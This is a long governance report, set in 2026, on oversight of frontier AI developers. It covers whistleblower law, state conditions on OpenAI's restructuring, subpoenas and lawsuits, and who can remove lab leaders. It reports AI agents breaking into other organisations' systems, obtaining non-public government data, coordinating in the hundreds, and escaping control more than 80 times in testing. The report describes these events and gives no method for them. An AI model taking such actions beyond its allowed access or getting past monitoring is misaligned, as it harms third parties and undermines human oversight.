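Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company must keep it from that person. This makes OpenAI's previously voluntary hotline a legal requirement and guarantees that reports reach the board.

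An employee who sues has to show that a protected report contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report. This standard suits mixed-motive cases such as Mitchell's, where an employee may have both broken a rule and angered her managers.

### Whether the protections fit the 2026 case

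Korbak and Balesni would probably count as covered employees, because they investigated a serious safety incident and worked on detecting dangerous behaviour. Wang also has a good argument, since safety cases are a way of assessing risk. A court would look at what each of them did, not only at their job titles.

SB 53 does not protect a report to an outside evaluator, even one the company has invited in. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak purely for what he told METR, he could not rely on the Act. The Act would not protect Balesni's discussions with Greenblatt either, however carefully he removed confidential details.

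The researchers would do better to rely on what they told OpenAI itself. Korbak says he raised concerns about monitoring for months, and Balesni took his to senior people. Such reports can qualify if they reached someone with authority over the researcher, or a covered colleague able to fix the problem. It is harder to show that their content qualifies. A general warning that future models may become difficult to monitor describes a serious risk, but a judge might not consider that risk a "specific and substantial danger". A warning that a particular model was running with inadequate monitoring and could attack outside systems would be more likely to qualify.

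If the researchers got past these hurdles, the burden of proof would help them greatly. OpenAI would have to identify the policy and the conduct behind the phrase "breach of trust", and give convincing evidence that it would have dismissed an employee who did the same thing but had never complained. The company may have that evidence, and a trial would let it clear its name.

The hotline would have been of little use to them because all three were already known for their views, so anonymity would not have helped. Korbak could also hardly have done his job as METR's contact through an anonymous form. The internal channel that SB 53 requires better suits the two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. If they had used it, the company would have had to inform its directors within three months, regardless of executives' views on the shipping schedule. There is no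 public record of whether they used it or whether the Safety and Security Committee saw their warnings.

To cover the researchers' dealings with METR, legislators would have to add outside evaluators to the list of people staff can report to. Developers would object that this puts their trade secrets at risk. Legislators could meet much of that objection by protecting staff only when they share safety information with evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, as METR's people at OpenAI had. Korbak's official conversations with them would then have been protected, but a private Signal chat might still have led to a dispute about whether he was reporting a danger or just talking to a colleague in the field.

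## California and Delaware: conditions on OpenAI and their enforcement

OpenAI's employees, donors and outside evaluators can seldom compel its directors to answer a question. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can, because OpenAI began as a charity. In October 2025 they let OpenAI restructure on conditions that they said would keep the charity in control and put safety first. A year later both were investigating the company, and in November 2026 California sued it. Neither of the state's two claims depends on those conditions, and it could have brought both against a company that had never been a charity.

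### Why two states had a say

State law makes the attorney general responsible for supervising charities, because a charity has no owners and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated in 2015, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

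In California, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act makes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, mainly responsible for supervising charitable trusts, protecting their assets and making charities follow their founding documents. It also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, such as OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco.

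The extent of California's authority was open to argument. Under the "internal affairs doctrine", courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about how a corporation governs itself, which would favour Delaware. Critics who petitioned Bonta in 2025 argued that the doctrine did not apply. In a letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) referred to the doctrine's "purported inapplicability" and maintained that it had met all its legal obligations. OpenAI and Bonta reached an agreement without a court ruling on the question. In it, OpenAI accepted a statement of California's authority over out-of-state nonprofits, but its directors' duties still follow Delaware law.

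Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. Bonta's investigation took a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In September 2025, Jennings and Bonta met with OpenAI and wrote to its board that the plan "is subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*.

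If either state had objected, OpenAI would probably have faced a long court case before it could restructure. It dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control and accepted 20 conditions. The newsletter Obsolete reported that, in return, the states let it abolish the caps on investors' profits.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's six-page agreement with the California Attorney General dates from 27 October 2025. Delaware's statement of no objection contains a nearly identical list of conditions, which Not For Private Gain has matched to California's paragraph by paragraph. The main difference is that only California's list requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California, subject to the directors' legal duties.

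The Foundation appoints the company's directors through its special shares, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision. Besides changes to the governance guidelines, these are:

- changing the company's mission
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more of the special shares
- creating other shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for some acquisitions
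- amending the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Foundation's rights

This list protects the Foundation well against losing control of the company. But the Foundation can influence ordinary budgets, contracts and research plans only by choosing the directors.

The condition critics value most is that the company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". But the agreement does not define these issues. They clearly include a decision to release a model with known flaws, but might not include a decision to buy computing power for a new product instead of for monitoring, which could affect safety just as much.

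The rule also binds only directors. The OpenAI staff who decided on 27 June 2026 to let suspicious agent activity continue were not directors, so the rule did not apply to their decision if nobody brought the question to the board. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general secured commitments about exactly this kind of decision. That is a reasonable view of what the states wanted, but the text does not go that far.

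The Safety and Security Committee keeps its power to halt releases. OpenAI must promptly give Bonta the contract that sets out the committee's right of approval and any material amendment to it, and must notify him before materially changing the committee's authority. The public does not get this information. OpenAI does not have to tell Bonta when the committee uses its powers.

California's text requires that, within a year, "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" is read literally, a newcomer such as Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, does not meet this condition. Critics have not raised this point, and Bonta is unlikely to sue over it. Delaware's summary requires only that two directors not serve on both boards, which Christiano's appointment achieves.

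OpenAI must give the state 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction of its special rights, or, in California's version, a move out of the state. The notice must include all material facts, and the 21 days do not start until it does. This requirement gives the state no veto, but if Bonta objects, he has three weeks to negotiate or go to court. A stock market listing, which OpenAI plans for 2027 or sooner, would require notice only if it involved one of these changes.

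OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and more often if needed. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations before these meetings. It must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. These terms do not require OpenAI to report a safety incident when it happens.

The agreement has no end date, and both sides must consent in writing to end it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. There are no fines for a breach. Because the agreement is not a court order, OpenAI would not be in contempt of court if it broke a promise, and Bonta would have to sue to enforce it.

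He kept all his other legal rights, and his consent depended on OpenAI having told him the truth and left out no material facts. If he found that it had misled him, he could argue that the consent no longer held. But a judge would be reluctant to undo the restructuring, because OpenAI has completed it and investors have bought shares in the new company. A judge would be even more reluctant once the company was listed on a stock exchange.

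### The first year

In its September 2026 review of the 20 conditions, Not For Private Gain confirmed compliance with five and presumed compliance with eight others because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated OpenAI partially compliant on protecting teenagers and other users, and potentially noncompliant on three conditions: the mission's priority on safety, the Foundation's resources, and directors' independence. The remaining three were uncertain or not yet due. Most of these ratings reflect missing information, not known breaches. Bonta's office could settle several of them from its own calendar and files, but it has published no such assessment.

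The table separates what OpenAI had to do from what the condition was for.

| Condition | Has OpenAI complied with the text? | Has the condition achieved its purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation controls the company | Yes, through its special shares | Partly; control is secure on paper but there is little evidence of its use |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The charter contains the rule, but outsiders cannot see how directors apply it | Doubtful after the Hugging Face attack |
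| The safety committee can halt releases | Yes | Partly; its chair testified to two formal delays |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Yes in Delaware; arguable in California | Barely; nine directors still sit on both boards |
| The company supplies the Foundation's staff and resources | Unknown, because the contract is secret | Doubtful; there is no public sign of staff for oversight |
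| Managers meet the attorney general's office | Presumably | Unknown; nothing about the meetings is public |
| The company publishes an annual report | The first fell due in late October 2026; it was not out in early September | Depends on whether it covers the committee's work and the year's incidents |

*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, reaches a similar verdict on the board: OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The critics had warned Bonta in May that the structure lacked sufficient safeguards for independent oversight.

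The report card is less careful about safety. It states that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the actual condition is weaker and requires only that the company supply what the Foundation "reasonably requires". If the Foundation asks for very little, the company can comply by giving very little. The critics would do better to ask what the Foundation has requested, since only its directors can make the condition effective.

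They also write that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but elsewhere on the same page they spread these closures over roughly two years, so some came before the agreement. The most relevant is the closure of the Preparedness team, which they place right before the Hugging Face attack. They accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, whereas Not For Private Gain found the mission unchanged since the restructuring. The two groups may be looking at different texts. The agreement fixes the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI can describe its mission differently elsewhere without breaching the agreement.

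When the states approved the deal, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Testimony about the two delays from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has since weakened that argument. OpenAI can also point out that, after the attack, it slowed its training runs and wrote to California's governor in favour of stronger rules, including independent audits and shutdown controls.

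OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough, had gone 17 months without an update by September, although the company had promised to review it at least once a year. It therefore did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had also planned to write safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before it had such a model, but it classed its Astra model as critical before writing them. In August, it made a welcome but late announcement that it would revise the framework.

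The agreement sets no minimum for the Foundation's spending. The Foundation owned 26 percent of the company after the restructuring, a stake worth about $130 billion. Not For Private Gain estimated that the stake was worth about $190 billion after a funding round in March 2026. That month the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is less than 1 percent of the stake. A private foundation would have to pay out 5 percent. Critics can object to the agreement's terms on this basis, but the Foundation's plan does not breach them.

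CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported when the deal was made that critics thought it had many gaps. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from Musk's lawsuit. New evidence about OpenAI's governance was a good reason to ask, since his consent was based on what the company had told him. But the formal investigation he announced in September was about the Hugging Face attack.

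### Subpoenas and lawsuits

| Action | Legal basis | What the state wants | Latest known position | Does it rely on the 2025 conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's subpoena, which Bonta announced on 1 October 2026 | The attorney general's investigative powers | Information on cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models | The state considers OpenAI's answers inadequate | Nothing in the announcement suggests it |
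| California's lawsuit, 16 November 2026 | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Court orders on monitoring and secure testing, repayment, surrender of profits, and penalties | No court has ruled on the allegations | No |
| Delaware's subpoena, reported on 2 November 2026 | Unclear | Information, following the Hugging Face attack | Under investigation in November | Unclear |
| Florida's lawsuit, 1 June 2026 | Consumer protection law, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance | An injunction on collecting young children's data, a finding of public nuisance, damages and penalties | In August a federal judge had yet to decide which court should hear it | No |

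California served its subpoena first. Attorney General Bonta said he wanted to find out whether OpenAI had failed in its responsibility to prevent its models from carrying out or enabling cyberattacks (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He also invited anyone with information to contact his office, which gives OpenAI's employees a place to report what they know.

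The state was not satisfied with the reply. According to its complaint, OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes this passage from a CyberScoop report. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI did publish long reports, but a subpoena is meant to obtain what a company has not chosen to publish. A judge could compare the state's questions with OpenAI's answers.

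California sued OpenAI within three months of the investigation's announcement. The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's argument that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The incidents alleged in the complaint include OpenAI models obtaining non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

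Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents". The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents could range from an agent opening a forbidden website to one stealing passwords, and IBTimes UK rightly cautions that they are not all confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them.

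Pusateri's main public defence, reported by CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, is that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem at every major lab. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious because hundreds of agents coordinated and the misbehaviour also reached the training process. Other companies' failures do not show whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or its public statements were true.

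Bonta had good reasons to rely on general law. To enforce the condition on safety, he would have to prove what OpenAI's directors considered when they made a decision, or that they made one at all. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can concentrate on what the company did and what it told the public. That law also provides for penalties, unlike the 2025 agreement. But the state can win without anyone finding out whether the board and its safety committee did their jobs. Evidence about the board and committee may still emerge, because the defendants include the OpenAI Foundation as well as OpenAI Group PBC.

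The Foundation's presence is odd because Bonta is also responsible for protecting its charitable assets. Any penalty the Foundation pays will come out of those assets, and any profits the company surrenders will reduce the value of the Foundation's stake.

The penalties may be small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways, and in New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations and imposed $375 million. For OpenAI's oversight, the orders California is seeking on how the company tests models matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants to force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing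 environments.

*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported Delaware's subpoena a year after Jennings approved the restructuring. The subpoena could reveal what the safety committee knew before the attack and whether the company gave the committee enough staff, which California's lawsuit does not address. Jennings has a clear interest in both questions as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. If she is investigating under consumer protection law instead, she may learn as much about the models but less about the directors.

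Florida, which had no part in the restructuring, is suing over harm to ChatGPT's users. Its complaint names Altman and five OpenAI corporate entities, according to PPC Land (2026). The state seeks a permanent injunction on collecting data from children under 13, a ruling that distributing ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one of the ten counts depends on a federal children's privacy law. Florida asked for the case to be returned to state court and accused OpenAI of stalling. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reported in August that the judge, Aileen Cannon, had not ruled after seven weeks. Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him.

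Florida's case is relevant to OpenAI's governance because it relies on evidence from Musk's lawsuit, including Greg Brockman's diary and Tasha McCauley's testimony. Florida has the resources of a state and, unlike Musk, no competing AI company, so it may get answers to some of the questions the Musk jury never reached.

Other states have used the same general laws:

- In June, 42 attorneys general served a joint subpoena that covered advertising, health data, minors and the tendency of models to flatter users, according to Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*.
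- On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state courts over ChatGPT's design, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) write in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.
- Iowa's attorney general leads 15 states that have asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack, Reuters reported in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.
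- The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena under the state's consumer protection law. It defines "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and its board members, so its questions can extend to the directors.

### Compulsion and its limits

Unlike the law firms and evaluators that OpenAI invites in, state attorneys general can demand documents without the company's consent and ask a court to enforce the demand. When they sue, they normally have to set out their allegations in public. Readers of California's complaint learned that OpenAI had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times, and could see what the state thought of the company's answers. Bonta's quarterly meetings with OpenAI's managers may also have produced useful information, but the public has seen none of it.

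California has found that a subpoena does not guarantee a useful answer. The state also needs people who can understand what it receives. To judge whether a testing environment was secure, for example, they must be able to read system logs and recognise a missing safeguard. Delaware dealt with a similar problem in 2025 by hiring Moelis, but Moelis is an investment bank and was hired to analyse a transaction.

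Under the 2025 agreement, Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. He could have them value a merger, for example, but he would have to use his own budget to find out how agents got past a safeguard. This gap is strange because the agreement's most important conditions concern safety.

Politics can make an attorney general too lenient or too harsh. In the agreement, California praised OpenAI for thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit, and Bonta listed its promise to stay in the state among his achievements. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but these economic interests may affect what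 he will accept in a settlement.

Most attorneys general are elected, and suing an unpopular company can win votes. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's announcement of the state's subpoena, referred to the company's "complete lack of oversight" before the investigation could have established it. An investigation that starts with a conclusion can still uncover good documents, but outsiders should trust those documents more than the press release.

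Bonta investigated for a year and a half before negotiating the 2025 agreement. The public can read its conditions, but not the information on which he based his consent. If he also settles the lawsuit privately, OpenAI may never have to answer his questions about the 80 incidents in public. A settlement that a judge approved as a court order would be stronger, because OpenAI would risk contempt if it broke the terms. Bonta could also use such a settlement to require OpenAI to tell his office promptly whenever it loses control of a model, a duty he did not obtain in 2025.

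## Who can replace the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. At Anthropic, by contrast, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect some of its directors, and the board oversees the chief executive. Google DeepMind's leader answers to a parent company. The men who run Meta and xAI each have most of the power over the directors who could remove them.

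Anthropic changed its arrangement in 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised more than $107 billion, including money from private sales to companies such as Google and Microsoft, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The new investors got very little say in who runs the company.

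### The trustees and their share

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its five trustees jointly hold a Class T share, which lets them elect directors but pays nothing and cannot be sold. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted such a shareholder. Directors have strong reasons to put returns first because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, but a dangerous AI model could harm people who never bought the company's shares or products. The trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic balances its investors' interests with those of everyone its conduct affects.

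Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a development charity; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, which supports charitable projects; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", the company said when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an expert in law and international affairs, joined. Anthropic does not explain what happens if it objects to a candidate.

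Matheny left because of a potential conflict of interest, and Christiano went to the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes the two as the trust's AI safety experts and says neither had been replaced by the end of May 2024. Shah was still chair in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees without a technical background can still notice when a chief executive evades questions, but they may need help judging whether a model is safe to release. METR's published reviews of Anthropic could provide some of that help.

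### How many directors the trust elects

The trust's power grew in stages. In December 2023 it could fill one of five board seats. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another LessWrong post, quotes the charter of the time. In the last stage under that charter, the trust would elect three of the five directors. This stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

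When Anthropic listed, the Class T share elected four of the board's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But the trust that holds this share controls only three of those seats by itself. It nominates the fourth director, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report. The remaining stockholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect the other three directors.

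The founders have a place on the nominating committee because the trust can elect most of the board. Nasdaq therefore treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that the committee must be independent. Anthropic used the exemption to appoint its president, Daniela Amodei, to the committee, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*. She also chairs the board, and her brother Dario is the chief executive. Her seat on the committee lets her help decide whether the trust has a board majority in practice.

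### The founders' share, and how to change the rules

Anthropic's seven founders all belong to Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share. This share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder who stays with Anthropic has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share. A majority decides, so while all seven remain, Dario Amodei needs the support of at least three other founders to control it.

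Public investors in Anthropic hold Class A shares, which will never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote. Strategic partners can receive Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. The founders' control ends about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows any takeover.

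Under the original 2023 design, the trustees could change the trust's powers by agreement with either the board or the other stockholders. A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could also change them without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong, and made the required supermajority rise as the trust gained seats.

Critics feared that investors would use the failsafe to remove a trust that cost them money. That danger now looks smaller, since public investors cannot outvote the founders. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the people best placed to overrule the trustees are the managers they are supposed to check and those managers' staff.

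Outsiders can study these rules much more closely than they could in 2023. At first they had little beyond Anthropic's own description and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the trust's lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Amy Simmerman, one of the lawyers who helped design the trust, later co-wrote the commentary on the *Drakes Landing* ruling that favoured flexibility for the boards of public benefit corporations. LessWrong readers then analysed the certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's 318-page prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, describes the share classes, the committees and the trust's rights, but it cannot show how the trustees have behaved in private.

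### If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei

Anthropic's trustees could not dismiss Amodei themselves, even if they concluded that he had misled the board about a safety test. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in December 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus either. The trustees would have to persuade the directors to dismiss him, or replace the directors who refused.

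Under Delaware's default rules, four votes are enough to dismiss a chief executive if all seven directors attend. The table assumes that Anthropic's charter and bylaws do not require more votes, and that the trust and the founders each replace any directors who disagree with them, where they have the power to do so.

| Who wants Amodei to go | Votes they can secure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 3 of 7 | He stays |
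| The trust and the director who needs the committee's consent | 4 of 7 | He is out |
| The trust and four of the seven founders | 6 of 7 | He is out |
| Four of the seven founders, without the trust | 3 of 7 | He stays |

The trust therefore needs the vote of at least one more director. This could be the fourth Class T director, who holds the seat partly because the trust nominated them, or a director elected by the other stockholders who finds the evidence convincing. If neither votes with the trust, the trustees are one vote short, and they cannot replace the fourth director without the committee that includes Amodei's sister.

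If the board did dismiss him, public shareholders could do little except sell their shares or sue. To sue over how the company balances profit and public benefit, they now need $2 million in shares. Before the listing, they needed 2 percent of the company, a stake worth $35 billion after the first day of trading. But the business judgment rule would probably protect the directors.

The founders could also fill their three seats with directors who wanted Amodei back, and ask employees to join them in overruling the trust. At OpenAI in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to resign unless the board gave way. Anthropic's employees would have similar financial reasons to side with the chief executive. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, although employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. If the trustees provoked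 a crisis before mid-May 2027, many employees' shares could lose value before they were able to sell most of them.

Large business partners would also have influence, even without votes. Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but it offered his colleagues jobs. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price and supply much of its computing power, so either could make Amodei a similar offer.

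The trustees could seek an investigation before attempting a dismissal. Four directors could order an investigation over Amodei's objection. If only three supported it, the trust could still learn a lot, because Delaware law lets any director inspect the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Amodei, so the committee would be a natural choice to begin the investigation if it has the authority to hire its own lawyers.

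### Companies where one owner or a parent decides

Google DeepMind's chief executive is easier to replace than Amodei. Alphabet owns the laboratory through Google, so Alphabet's management can remove him or send in investigators without asking him. This works well if the problem is confined to the laboratory, but is no use if he is following orders from the managers above him. In 2020 and 2021, Google's managers reviewed their own treatment of Timnit Gebru and published no findings.

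An investigation of Alphabet's chief executive would need the support of its directors, who depend on Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The two co-founders have long held most of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither is the chief executive, so they could back the directors against him. That could not happen at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the votes. Meta's directors could legally dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to replace them.

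For years, Zuckerberg's control let Meta resist activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the same issue, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The shareholders may have been right early, but they could not force Meta to act, and the pressure that worked came from outside the company.

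xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which listed in June 2026. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, and Reuters reported that the listing concentrated power in his hands. He can replace whoever manages xAI from day to day. If directors wanted to investigate Musk himself, they would have to do it at SpaceX, where he has great influence over whether they keep their seats.

All four businesses now belong to listed companies. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee must consist of independent directors and can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. A chief executive cannot veto this, even if he controls most of the votes. But the committee's main job is to oversee accounts and financial controls. It could easily justify investigating a false statement to investors about safety, but would find it harder to justify investigating whether the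 leader ignored his own researchers.

| Company | Who can dismiss its leader | Who could order an investigation over the leader's objection | Who could replace the investigators' overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four of seven directors | Four directors, or the audit committee within its remit | The trust and the founders, each for their own seats |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's management or board | Page and Brin, if they still have a majority and agree |
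| Meta | The board, on paper | The board, or the audit committee within its remit | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Musk; for an inquiry into Musk, SpaceX's board or audit committee | Largely Musk |

The main difference between Anthropic and Meta is that Amodei cannot protect his position alone. He needs other founders to vote with him, and even together the founders do not choose most of the directors. The founders have worked together for so long that they may be reluctant to vote against one another, but they have the power to do so.

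### What the companies promise in writing

Voting rights determine who can remove a leader, but they give little indication of whether the board routinely considers safety. Some companies describe this in their safety frameworks, their policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

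On board-level oversight, OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90 percent. Anthropic scored 25 percent, and the other nine companies scored 10 percent or less. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at only 34 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest score, at 8 percent.

Stelling and colleagues found even less evidence that companies have separate people whose job is to challenge managers. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, although Anthropic scored 75 percent. The frameworks often don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. These gaps are hard to excuse by saying the technology is new, because banks and airlines have had such roles for decades and a company that copied its competitors' best practices would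 score 75 percent on governance.

These scores measure only written commitments. OpenAI earned 90 percent for its board's role in December 2025, and six months later its staff decided to let suspicious agent activity continue, possibly without any director hearing of it. Anthropic's trustees can remove three directors whether or not the company's safety framework gives the board much of a role. A high score is still useful to outsiders because it gives them a specific promise to compare with what the company later does.

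### The case for the trust, and the doubts

The best argument for the trust is that it separates the people who judge the directors from the people who run the business. The trustees gain nothing if Anthropic releases a profitable model early. They also don't manage the company, so they can replace a weak director without having to find a new chief executive over a weekend, as OpenAI's board had to. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim.

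After Altman's dismissal, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Hadfield thought it could. She is probably right, because directors elected by the trust could still dismiss a popular chief executive and face a revolt. If Israel was right, the trust would be less useful as a check.

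Another objection is that such guardians can do harm when they act. Fortune (2026) reports on a paper which argues that OpenAI's old directors hurt both investors and the mission they were protecting, because Altman stayed and the people most concerned about safety left. This is a fair description of the result, but it is at least as much a reason to prepare and support guardians better as to go without them, because a company whose guardians never act has no protection against a dangerous leader.

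Sceptics mainly complain that nobody has seen the trust win a dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out before the listing that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The prospectus has answered some of the post's questions about the rules, but not whether the trust can act against stockholders' wishes. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to make the effort to remove them, and might not be able to remove a majority. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

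Anthropic has called the trust an experiment and wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". It says stockholders could change the rules without the trustees' consent because the company needs a way to correct mistakes in an untried design. It also expects the trust to deal with extreme events and long-range questions, not everyday business. On this view, the trustees would rarely intervene at a company that behaved well. But outsiders would also see few interventions if the trustees were too weak or too deferential to object.

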